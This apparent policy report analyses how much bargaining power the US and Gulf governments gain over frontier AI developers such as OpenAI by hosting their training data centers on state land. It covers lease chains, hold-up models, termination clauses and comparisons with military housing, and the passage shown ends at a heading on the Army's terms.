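# Government leverage over AI developers that comes from hosting their training compute

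## What a government controls when it hosts AI training

Training an advanced AI model takes a data center that draws as much electricity as a city. Most such data centers are on private land, but since 2025 the United States government has been offering federal land for them. Latitude Media traces the program to a January 2025 executive order from the Biden administration, which the Trump administration kept and expanded. In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 candidate sites, including national laboratories and old uranium plants. The Army and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the West, now have projects too.

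A host government is one that owns the land, power supply or buildings on which AI training depends. Training compute is the chips, buildings, power and networks used to train a model. The companies of most interest are frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable in existence. A host government may be able to end a frontier developer's access to a site, cut its electricity or send in inspectors, perhaps under a contract and without passing a law. Its leverage depends on what it owns, which in the American projects is mostly the land.

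### The layers of a site

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of chips each take a slice of data and calculate how the weights should change. They then exchange results over a fast network, update the weights and repeat the process for weeks or months. The chips have to keep in step, so a fault in the power or the network can stall all of them. Developers therefore save a copy of the weights at intervals. After a power cut, they lose the work done since the last copy and the time until power returns.

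The bottom layers of a site are the land, the electricity and the building with its cooling equipment, which the industry calls "land, power and shell". SB Energy (2026), a data center builder that belongs to the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, used that phrase in a joint announcement with the chip maker Nvidia to distinguish the site from the computers inside it. On federal land, the government usually keeps title to the ground, a utility or private power company supplies the electricity, and the company that leases the ground owns whatever it builds there. For example, under the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the lease covers only land, with no utilities unless the parties negotiate them, and the tenant designs, finances, builds, owns, operates and eventually dismantles the data center.

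The next layer, the chips and the network that joins them, usually belongs to the AI developer or to a company that rents it to the developer. According to Quartr's summary of SB Energy's prospectus, the builder supplies everything up to and including the racks, and customers bring the servers and chips. This layer accounts for much of the cost. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one Ohio campus will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

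The weights are the top layer. The developer owns them, and they are the only layer that can be moved quickly. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. A government that shuts a site can stop further training there, but that doesn't give it the model or stop the developer from running a copy elsewhere.

### From the government to the developer

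The government usually leases the land to a company other than the AI developer. This company, the site tenant, is often a builder or investor. It signs a ground lease, a long lease of land on which the tenant builds at its own expense. It then leases the finished data center, or capacity in it, to the developer.

The best-documented chain from a government landowner to an AI developer is at the old Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant near Piketon, Ohio. The Department of Energy owns the land. The department's tenant there is Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, and the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) describes the party leasing the land as an affiliate of SB Energy. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will use it under a 20-year lease from SB Energy, not from the United States.

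According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, Nvidia has provided a guarantee that applies if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or fails to pay its rent. Nvidia would then generally pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum lease value and whatever a new tenant or a sale brings in, up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia may also have the option of taking over the lease. A company the government didn't choose could therefore replace OpenAI, unless the ground lease gives the government a say.

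### Landlord, utility, customer, regulator

Governments deal with a training site in four different roles, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

As landlord, a government has the rights in its lease, which include collecting rent and may include entering the property or ending the lease early. It can use those rights only against the company that signed the lease, not against a rival developer on private land.

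A government that acts as a utility sells the site power or water. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority supplies electricity around Oak Ridge. At Portsmouth, a private utility, AEP Ohio, owns the power lines, but OpenAI (2026) wrote that the project is working with the Department of Energy to use the plant's existing water system. The department could therefore end up supplying water there as well as land.

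A government that buys computing or AI services has leverage as a customer because it can stop buying. The Oak Ridge solicitation partly fits this description, since one of the department's aims is to support the neighboring national laboratory's own computing needs from as early as October 2028. A host government can also ask for computing power instead of rent, which combines the roles of landlord and customer.

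A regulator's powers come from statute, so they apply regardless of who owns the land, and ending a lease does not change them. SB Energy needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers for its work on private land beside the Portsmouth plant, and it would need one even if the Department of Energy had offered no land.

The roles often belong to different governments. At Paducah, Kentucky, the federal government owns the land, but a state commission has to approve the electricity agreement. In Ohio, Pike County is bargaining with SB Energy over payments in place of property tax. The federal government can also provide funding. In *Portsmouth Data Center*, a filing with the federal body that coordinates permits, SB Energy expected no federal financing for the data centers but reported a Commerce Department award for the gas plants, under a trade agreement with Japan. Whoever controls that funding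 also has some leverage over the project, separate from the landlord's.

Leverage is the ability to change a developer's conduct by threatening to withdraw or take something the developer depends on. A government that owns the land has leverage only if the developer needs the site and believes the government would carry out the threat. The chain of leases makes this harder because SB Energy doesn't decide how OpenAI trains or tests its models, so a threat to SB Energy's ground lease can change OpenAI's testing only indirectly. The government must either get its conditions written into both leases or count on OpenAI giving in to save the site.

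### Which projects exist, and which leases are signed

Portsmouth is furthest along, and both main leases there are now in place. The Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026), an environmental notice of April 29, records that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC has leased about 189 acres, the first batch of a phased lease. Latitude Media reported four months after the March groundbreaking that OpenAI had not signed the second lease. On August 17, OpenAI announced that it had signed, for about 8 gigawatts of computing. The campus is to have at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, but developers often count only the electricity that reaches the computers. OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

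It also wrote that it wants the capacity for "frontier training" and to meet growing demand for its products. The Permitting Council (2026), the federal body that coordinates permits, calls the project a "frontier training AI data center". Portsmouth will therefore be a real case of a government hosting AI training once the data center is built.

It isn't yet clear how much of the complex the government will host. In March the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) put the initial phase on the 189 federal acres. Two months later SB Energy applied to the state for permission to build a 10-gigawatt complex on about 1,016 acres of private land nearby. The company told the local broadcaster WOUB that there would be a single complex spread over both sites and that it hadn't settled the split, as Forster (2026) reported in *A company's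 plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*. The filing with the permitting body gave a larger figure for the private land, about 2,700 acres. If the government leased nothing beyond the initial 189 acres, it would host about 7 percent of the resulting 2,889 acres.

Even the first phase may be built on private land next to the federal site. In August it was still unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would stand on the federal site, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). Data Center Frontier found that the federal permitting dashboard described two data center buildings on roughly 1,300 private acres. A term sheet of November 18 lists up to 17 buildings for the full campus (Pike County, 2026). If the campus's eight gigawatts were split evenly among 17 buildings, each would have about 470 megawatts, so two would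 be enough for the whole 800-megawatt first phase. This estimate isn't based on a site plan, but it suggests that the federal government could be the project's best-known landlord and still have no lease over the computers OpenAI uses first.

There is also no data center to threaten yet. *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Four Points News, 2026) quotes the company's filings, which listed Portsmouth as still "under development" in September, while two other projects were under construction. The county's term sheet has construction beginning in 2026. Salley (2026) reported in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the term sheet is non-binding and that the county had signed no definitive agreement when it approved the terms.

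At the other sites, the government has mostly chosen companies to negotiate with. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a plan for Paducah, another former enrichment plant, in which the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate the campus and the power company NextEra would own the generating plant. Tamborrino's *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (2026) reported that the companies and the department had signed a partnership. A partnership is less than a ground lease, and the department's announcement doesn't mention a signed lease.

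The wording is blunter for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, picked the contractor Amentum for the site but wrote that selection "does not constitute a final lease award" (NNSA, 2026). The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) likewise calls its two deals "not yet final". The Army is using enhanced use leases, which are long leases of spare military land to private parties, who pay in cash, in kind or both.

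| Site | Host agency | Plan | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Department of Energy | About 8 GW of computing, on federal and private land | First ground lease in place by April 2026; OpenAI's lease from SB Energy announced August 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Department of Energy | 1.8 GW campus | Brookfield and NextEra chosen; partnership announced July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | NNSA | 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of generation | Amentum chosen to negotiate a phased lease, July 2026 |
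| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Department of Energy | Data centers, power plants or both on about 245 acres | Offers due December 1, 2025 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Department of Energy | Data center on laboratory land | Solicitation issued; applicants must buy their own water rights |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | U.S. Army | Data center on about 1,384 acres | Exclusive negotiations with the investment firm Carlyle, March 2026 |
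| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | U.S. Army | Data center on about 1,201 acres | Exclusive negotiations with the data center company CyrusOne, March 2026 |
| Townsite, near Boulder City, Nevada | Bureau of Land Management | Data center on 81 acres once meant for solar panels | Approved; under appeal in mid-2026 |

Townsite appears to be the first data center the Bureau of Land Management has approved on its land. Environmental groups and local officials appealed, arguing that the bureau had reused an old solar permit to avoid a new environmental review.

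The announcements for Paducah, Savannah River, Fort Bliss and Dugway name investors, builders and power companies, but no AI developer. It is too early to say whose conduct a lease at these sites could influence, or whether the computers will train frontier models.

### The example site

Because so little exists yet, a hypothetical case with invented figures is more useful for calculation. The example site is an 800-megawatt data center, the size of Portsmouth's first phase, on federal land under a 50-year ground lease. The site tenant owns $12 billion of buildings and power equipment. The developer owns $20 billion of chips and gets a fifth of its computing from the site, so its total would be 4,000 megawatts if its other sites are similar. The government owns the land but none of the $32 billion of property on it.

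These figures are also on the low side. The example comes to $40 billion per gigawatt. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times estimate of up to $500 billion for Portsmouth. Over 8 gigawatts, that is up to $62.5 billion per gigawatt, or $50 billion for an 800-megawatt site.

Paducah's price of more than $100 billion gives a wider range because Tamborrino reports two capacities, 1.8 gigawatts of utility supply and about 1.2 gigawatts of computing. Scaled to 800 megawatts, the cost is about $44 billion using the utility figure and $67 billion using the computing figure. The project also includes a large gas plant and batteries, which the example leaves out, and neither published total separates chips from buildings. A real site of this size might cost from 40 percent more than the example to about twice as much,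 and the tenant and the developer would have correspondingly more to lose.

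## How much bargaining power hosting gives

A host government has more bargaining power over an AI developer after a data center is built than before, because the buildings can't be moved. This power is limited because the developer may have other sites, and the government may itself lose a lot by carrying out a threat.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company has chosen a plot of government land but has built nothing on it. If the government raises the rent, the company can build elsewhere. Once it has put $12 billion of buildings and power equipment on the land, leaving means abandoning them, so it may accept almost any demand that costs less than leaving. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The amount at risk is what the investment is worth where it stands, minus what the company could get by moving it or selling it.

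Contracts reduce the problem but can't remove it. The parties to a 50-year ground lease signed in 2026 can't foresee every safety test or security rule that a government might want in 2040. They will have to bargain again, when leaving has become expensive for the developer. A landlord can also use a right meant for one purpose to get something else. For example, if a lease requires government approval for each new building, officials could delay approval until the developer agrees to share its test results.

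Investors expect that a government may change the terms after they build, so they first ask for protection, such as narrow termination clauses and a promise of compensation. Companies that invest abroad also rely on treaties that restrict a host country's ability to do this. Without protection, investors may build less, build elsewhere or insist on cheaper land. A government that wants a large data center quickly may therefore have to sign away some of the leverage it would gain from hosting.

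Sometimes the government depends too heavily on a data center to end the hosting arrangement. For example, if the national laboratory at Oak Ridge came to rely on the data center planned next to it, closing the data center would damage the government's own research.

### The obsolescing bargain

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how this kind of bargain changes over time in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and colleagues (2009) call his "obsolescing bargain" the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

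The standard cases are mines and oil fields. At the start, the company has the money and expertise, nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, and other countries also want the company's investment. The host government offers low taxes and a long concession. Then the company invests, the mine turns out to be profitable, and local people learn to run it. The company can't move the mine, so the government raises taxes or demands a share of the ownership. Foreign manufacturers in India had a similar experience over about fifteen years, after the country passed restrictive laws.

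This account fits the land, power and shell of an AI site well, since a substation or a cooling plant is about as hard to move as a mine shaft, but it fits the chips badly because the developer can move them by truck. Chips make up $20 billion of the $32 billion of property at the example site. The developer can also choose them separately from the building. In December 2026, OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of its own custom chips in a data center that it will lease from SB Energy, according to Emirates 24|7's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026).

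Chips also go out of date. A mine can produce for decades from the original investment, but if chips last five years, a site needs about ten sets of them over a 50-year lease. The developer can put each new set somewhere else, so the government has to attract the investment again each time.

Moving the chips is hard. A set that draws 800 megawatts needs another building with that much power and cooling, and a developer that had one would probably be using it already. In the meantime, $20 billion of chips would lose about $330 million in value a month, assuming they depreciate evenly over five years.

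Building in phases also protects the companies. The first phase at Portsmouth is 800 megawatts, a tenth of the 8 gigawatts OpenAI has signed for. If the Department of Energy made harsh demands after that phase, it would risk losing the other nine-tenths. By Vernon's reasoning, the department's bargaining position would be strongest after the last phase, which is years away.

A government that evicts an AI developer can look for another developer to take the building, so it doesn't need to learn how to train models itself. While computing is scarce, the search probably wouldn't take long. This gives it an advantage over governments that took over copper mines, which had to find people who could run the mines and buyers for the copper.

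### A simple model

Let D be what it would cost the developer to meet a demand. Let L be the developer's loss if the government carries out its threat, and p the chance that it does. Refusing costs the developer p × L on average, so it does better to yield if:

p × L > D

At the example site, L has two parts. The first is the $12 billion of buildings and power equipment. The site tenant owns these, but we assume the developer bears the loss, as it might if its own lease required it to keep paying rent. The second is a 12-month delay while the developer finds room elsewhere, which costs $0.5 billion a month. About two-thirds of the monthly cost is the falling value of idle chips, and the rest is lost business. L excludes the chips' $20 billion price because the developer keeps them.

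L = $12 billion + (12 × $0.5 billion) = $18 billion

If the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the government will act, its expected loss (p × L) is $1.8 billion, so it should accept any demand that costs less than that.

Spare capacity elsewhere would reduce the largest demand the developer would accept. The site supplies 800 of the developer's 4,000 megawatts, so replacing all of it would require a quarter of the other 3,200 megawatts to be free. If that much spare capacity cut the delay to two months, L would fall to $13 billion and the largest successful demand to $1.3 billion. A demand costing $1.5 billion would then fail, although it would succeed if the developer had no spare capacity.

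It matters even more who pays for the empty buildings:

| Developer's position | Buildings | Delay | L | Largest demand at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears the building loss, no spare capacity | $12 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Bears the building loss, has spare capacity | $12 billion | $1 billion | $13 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Tenant bears the building loss, no spare capacity | $0 | $6 billion | $6 billion | $0.6 billion |
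| Tenant bears the building loss, spare capacity | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |

The government's leverage over the developer is 18 times larger in the first row than in the last, though the land and the threat are the same. That leverage therefore depends heavily on the terms between the site tenant and the developer, even though the government isn't a party to them. Compensation for the buildings would lower L in the same way.

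If the buildings also lose value evenly over 20 years, they are worth $6 billion after ten, which lowers L in the first row to $12 billion and the largest demand to $1.2 billion.

This calculation holds only if the government makes no further demands once the developer yields. If it can return next year with another demand, yielding only lowers the developer's risk of losing the site. Suppose yielding would cut that risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. It is then worth 6 percent of $18 billion, or $1.08 billion, to the developer, which should refuse any demand that would cost more. The government can therefore ask for more the first time if it can bind itself not to ask again.

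### When a threat is credible

The developer also has to believe that the government would end the lease, and it has reason to believe this only if the government would gain more than it lost. Ending the lease after a developer has refused a demand doesn't produce the thing demanded, so the gain has to come from something else. Officials might want to stop a training run that they think is dangerous, free the site for another company, or show other tenants that they carry out their threats.

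A government that breaks its contract with an AI developer it hosts loses rent and local jobs and may have to pay compensation, and future tenants will ask for better terms. After a government breaks its contract with one foreign company, other companies from the same country tend to reduce their investments.

If ending the lease would cost the government $4 billion and the concession it wanted was worth only $1.5 billion, it would have no reason to carry out the threat. A developer that understood this would put p, the probability that the government would end the lease after a refusal, close to zero. At p = 0.01, even a developer that stood to lose $18 billion would concede at most $180 million.

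Nobody has a good estimate of p for an AI site, because no government has ended a frontier developer's lease. The nearest federal example suggests p isn't negligible. Latitude Media reported that the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion since March 2026 to give up nine lease areas. The administration wanted to end the projects, not to change the companies' conduct. An AI developer may therefore have to worry that a future government will dislike data centers, as well as that it will make demands, and concessions may do nothing to reduce the first risk.

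### Military housing

The US military has leased land to private housing companies since the 1990s, which provides a long record for judging how much bargaining power a government gets from owning the land. *Military Housing* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the usual arrangement. A military service leases land to a company for 50 years and hands over the existing houses. The company then renovates, builds and manages the homes. The Army and Navy generally also invested in the projects as partners, and the Air Force generally lent money to the developers. Private companies now hold 99 percent of family housing at domestic bases, about 203,300 homes, according to GAO's *Military Housing* (2023).

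The military services were landlords, and in many projects also investors or lenders, but their control was weak. The opening statement at a U.S. House hearing cited military spouses' testimony about lead, mold, rodents and ineffective oversight. GAO found that yearly walk-throughs covered only a few homes at some bases. A common performance measure tracked how quickly a company responded to a repair request, but not whether it fixed the problem. GAO also found that the Army wasn't enforcing one of its requirements, so it might not have an accurate picture of the projects' financial health.

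The government had difficulty changing the terms later. When auditors recommended common standards for repair records, the Department of Defense said it could not mandate changes to the existing project documents, according to GAO. The Air Force had to negotiate new performance measures with the owners, and by February 2021 it had final agreements with two of its five partners.

Congress passed reforms in December 2019, but the Department of Defense needed the companies' consent to put some of them into effect. According to GAO, by March 2023, 11 of the 14 companies had voluntarily agreed to all 18 items in a new list of tenants' rights, and the other three had agreed to 16. The department owned the land and had Congress's support, but it still had to ask for these agreements, and reaching this level of agreement took more than three years after the law passed.

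The department can terminate a whole project, but GAO reported in 2023 that the department had never seen a need to. The model suggests that companies had little to fear from that threat because carrying it out would have left the military to look after the homes of thousands of families and might have lost it money it had invested or lent. According to GAO's 2020 report, department officials and the housing companies were also concerned that the reforms could damage the projects' finances. A government that depends on its tenant has reason to worry about damaging the tenant's finances.

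Smaller threats seem to have worked better. The department can withhold incentive fees, put a company on an improvement plan or replace one company within a project. Department officials told the auditors that companies have typically been willing to withdraw when pressed over poor performance. This is the officials' own account, and removing a bad manager is easier than changing how a good one behaves. At an AI site, the government might likewise manage to replace the company that runs the cooling equipment, but that would have little effect on how OpenAI trains its models.

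The comparison is limited because families stationed at a base need homes near it, while a government that hosts an AI developer may not use the site's computing at all. If it doesn't, it would lose less by closing the site, so its threats would be more believable than the military's were.

### The Trump-Musk dispute

On June 5, 2025, President Trump and Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI developer xAI, fell out publicly over a tax and spending bill. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money in the budget was to terminate Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Reuters estimated that about $22 billion in SpaceX contracts was at risk. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

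Neither man carried out his threat, and the reasons fit the model. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. Canceling them would have hurt the government badly, so a broad cancellation was unlikely however much SpaceX stood to lose. SpaceX would have lost one of its largest customers if it had grounded Dragon.

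The dispute concerned contracts, not land, but a host government that relies on a developer's models or computing would face the same calculation. The dispute also showed two effects that the formula leaves out. First, a threat can be expensive for a company even if nobody carries it out. Shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, fell about 14 percent that day. Second, threats lead people to look for alternatives. The Washington Post reported within days that NASA and Pentagon officials had urged SpaceX's competitors to speed up their own rockets and spacecraft. A developer with a hostile host government would presumably start looking for other sites, which would lower L before the next dispute.

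### Foreign states as hosts

American developers are also taking data center space in the Gulf, where a foreign state is the host and the U.S. government controls the supply of chips. The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the campus's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts and describes it as the largest deployment of its kind outside the United States.

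Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the company in charge of the campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion computing cluster. Its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

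Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8, 2026, that Stargate UAE's first two buildings, built for its first 200 megawatts, were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is only now entering commissioning, so the computers still have to be tested before customers can rely on them. The 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. Abu Dhabi is still ahead of Portsmouth, which has no data center yet.

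Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Several people familiar with the project told Reuters that its later phases would probably become a network of sites across the country, The Straits Times reported. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the buildings would make them harder to destroy, but it wouldn't much weaken the UAE's bargaining position, because the same government would host all of them.

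It isn't clear how much of this computing will go to training. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect the country's government agencies and businesses to the most advanced models, which means running models rather than training them. If that is its main use, losing the site would interrupt service to customers in the region but do little to delay OpenAI's next model.

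The UAE also has a lot to lose from a quarrel. In return for American chips, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. A US rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets UAE government agencies and the companies G42 and Core42 receive advanced AI chips without a license. American companies operating there, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can too (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

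The export approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The companies must become American by then or apply again. G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, and experts cited by Hancock (2026) in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* see a sale as a way to keep its access to chips. Washington may therefore change who owns the host company even though it owns none of the land.

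Because chips have a short life, bargaining power shifts from the host to whoever controls the supply of new ones. G42 will need replacements every few years, and Washington can set conditions each time. The rule also covers transfers within the UAE, so Washington has a legal say over who may receive chips already in the country, though it might not be able to enforce this against a government that physically holds them.

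Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position than the UAE. Its AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, and the country doesn't have the UAE's export status. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to both G42 and Humain (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Earlier that day, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000, so the authorization covered at most 6 percent of its plan.

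Humain's projects are mostly at an early stage:

- **With xAI:** Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center in November 2025.
- **With Nvidia:** Humain plans up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, in phases from late 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).
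- **At Neom, a new city on the Red Sea:** A 360-megawatt campus is under construction and should start operating in phases from late 2027. Its first customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, has a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts, as reported in Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

A host that is still looking for customers and money can't demand much. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on state funding, and Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public by 2029. Humain is also trying to make developers depend on it. Hancock reported that Humain's planned venture fund, of $10 billion or more, will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers for some of their computing or to employ people in the country.

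The US government has been tightening its control over hosts in general. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, sets limits on foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The department warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule also restored chip license requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes Saudi Arabia.

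The United States also depends on the UAE. It wants the UAE's help against Iran and its investment at home, so cutting off chips would hurt both countries. OpenAI also has reasons to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi. It has signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and funds from the region are reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. An investor can threaten to withhold money whether or not it hosts computers.

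Washington can also use export law to act directly against American developers, wherever their computers are. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The UAE has no comparable legal power over an American company's models, so its leverage depends much more on its land, electricity and money.

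## Ending the lease

The calculations for the example site assumed that the government could end the lease whenever a developer refused a demand. In practice, the government needs a legal basis, and the choice of basis affects how quickly it can act, who keeps the buildings and whether it has to pay for them.

### How a lease can end

A lease expires when its term runs out and the parties don't renew it. The government needs no reason to let it expire, but under a 50-year lease it has to wait 50 years. The Army's latest offer is for 25-year leases that it might extend. In November 2026 it invited proposals for power plants and data centers on nine bases, as Cook (2026) reported in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*. If the tenant can't extend without the Army's consent, the Army could ask for new safety conditions in return. But the tenant might not have much to lose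 by then. At the example site, the original buildings would have lost all their value after 20 years.

Termination for cause means ending a lease because the tenant broke it, for example by not paying rent. The government usually has to send written notice first and give the tenant time to fix the problem ("cure the default").

Termination for convenience is the government's contractual right to end an agreement even if the other party has done nothing wrong. Federal purchasing contracts routinely include it. A lease of federal land isn't a purchase, so the government has this right over a data center only if the lease grants it.

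Statutory revocation is similar, but the power comes from an act of Congress. In a negotiated buyout, the tenant agrees to give up its lease, usually for money, so the government doesn't have to prove fault. Physical eviction is the last step, needed only if the tenant stays after its right to the land has ended. Officers then remove the tenant's people and property.

A government can also put pressure on a tenant without ending the lease. Under a phased lease like Portsmouth's, it could decline to lease the next piece of land, which wouldn't break the contract unless the tenant already had a right to that land.

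### The Energy Department's terms at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy's 2025 solicitation for Oak Ridge sets out the terms the department wanted as a landlord before any bargaining. It won't lead to a lease soon. In a January 2026 version of the notice, *Request for Proposals* (2026), the department announced that it had paused all its solicitations for AI and energy projects on its land while it reviewed them. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that a spokesman said in August that the department had received proposals for Oak Ridge but was turning them down for now to concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

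The Portsmouth terms may be quite different. For example, the Oak Ridge solicitation was open only to companies under majority American ownership and control, and SB Energy might not qualify because it belongs to SoftBank.

The Department of Energy can sell or lease land that the government originally acquired for nuclear purposes, as Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*. This power comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the main law on the American nuclear program, and from the law that created the department. The Atomic Energy Act's general leasing power doesn't include a right to cancel leases, so the department has to write one into each lease.

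At Oak Ridge the department reserved a right to terminate "under certain conditions to be defined in the Lease Agreement". The solicitation lists a draft ground lease as an appendix, but its list of requirements doesn't give the conditions. They could be as narrow as unpaid rent or as broad as any reason the department chooses, and the difference could be worth billions of dollars to the tenant.

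Breaching any of several other requirements could also be grounds for termination for cause. The tenant may use the land only for purposes that the lease expressly permits, and the use must be compatible with the mission of the department's site. The tenant also may not do anything that "adversely affects the adequate protection of the health and safety" of the project's workers, the community or the government.

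That last rule would be weak grounds for an official to end a lease over a training run they thought was dangerous. The solicitation gives "security and operational incompatibility" as the reason for the ban, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of hazards on the site, not of what a model might do after training. If the government wants to be able to end a lease over a failed safety test, it should write that condition into the lease.

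**Foreign influence.** The solicitation describes in detail how foreign influence could lead the department to terminate a lease. The department reviews every proposal for "undue foreign influence" and keeps monitoring the project for the life of the lease. Under clauses that the department may require, listed in Appendix C, the tenant would have to give advance notice of certain events, such as a new investor or lender from a foreign country of concern, or a change in its board of directors. If the department finds a risk, it can order changes. If the changes can't reduce a significant risk enough, it can terminate the lease. The tenant can't appeal the department's decision on the review, although it might still be able to go to court.

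The department can also require that a particular person or company take no part in the project. If an AI developer counts as a participant, the department could order it off the site and leave the tenant's lease in place. This would affect the developer directly, unlike a threat to the ground lease. But the department can do this only because of foreign influence, so it probably couldn't remove an American developer with American money merely for refusing a safety test.

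The tenant can't transfer or sublet the property without written approval, which the department may withhold "for any justifiable reason". A developer that rents a whole data center from the site tenant would normally be a subtenant. If the Portsmouth lease has a similar clause, the department could have refused to approve OpenAI's lease, and it could refuse to let Nvidia take over that lease if Nvidia tried.

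The department's right to approve developers may be more useful for safety than its right to terminate. It could make approval depend on the developer accepting testing or security conditions, without threatening to close anything. But it can do this only when a developer arrives or changes, so a 20-year sublease might give it only one chance.

The department may sign a conditional lease before finishing the environmental and historic reviews that federal law requires. If it then decides against the project, the lease terminates. By then the tenant will have paid for designs and permit applications but generally can't have started building, so it has much less to lose than it would later.

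### Who keeps the buildings

When an Oak Ridge lease expires or is terminated early, the tenant has to remove the buildings and restore the land at its own expense. The department can instead choose to keep some or all of the improvements "without compensation", subject to applicable law. The clause makes no exception for a tenant that has done nothing wrong.

This changes the earlier reasoning about whether a threat is credible. Suppose again that ending the lease would cost the government $4 billion in lost rent and other harm. If the buildings at the example site are ten years old, they are worth $6 billion. A government that keeps them and finds another tenant comes out $2 billion ahead, even without the concession it asked for.

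If the government could keep the buildings after ending the lease, the developer would have good reason to believe a threat to end it, but less reason to give in. A government that profits from ending the lease may do so even if the developer cooperates. A right to keep the buildings is therefore hard to combine with a broad right to terminate, and investors would presumably insist on narrowing one or the other.

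This clause probably doesn't cover the chips. It applies to "structures or improvements", and tenants can generally take removable equipment with them. But the solicitation's description of the project includes "specialized computing equipment", so a careful developer would want the lease to state that its servers, worth $20 billion at the example site, aren't improvements.

The department may not want the buildings, so it requires a decommissioning bond, which pays for demolition if the tenant doesn't. After demolition, it may monitor the restored land for more than five years. On the 95 acres beside the national laboratory, the tenant has to finish decommissioning at least 24 months before the lease ends. The tenant can plan for that if the lease runs to its scheduled end, although it loses the last two years of use. A sudden termination wouldn't leave time to meet the deadline, so the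 final lease would need a separate rule for that case.

### The Army's terms

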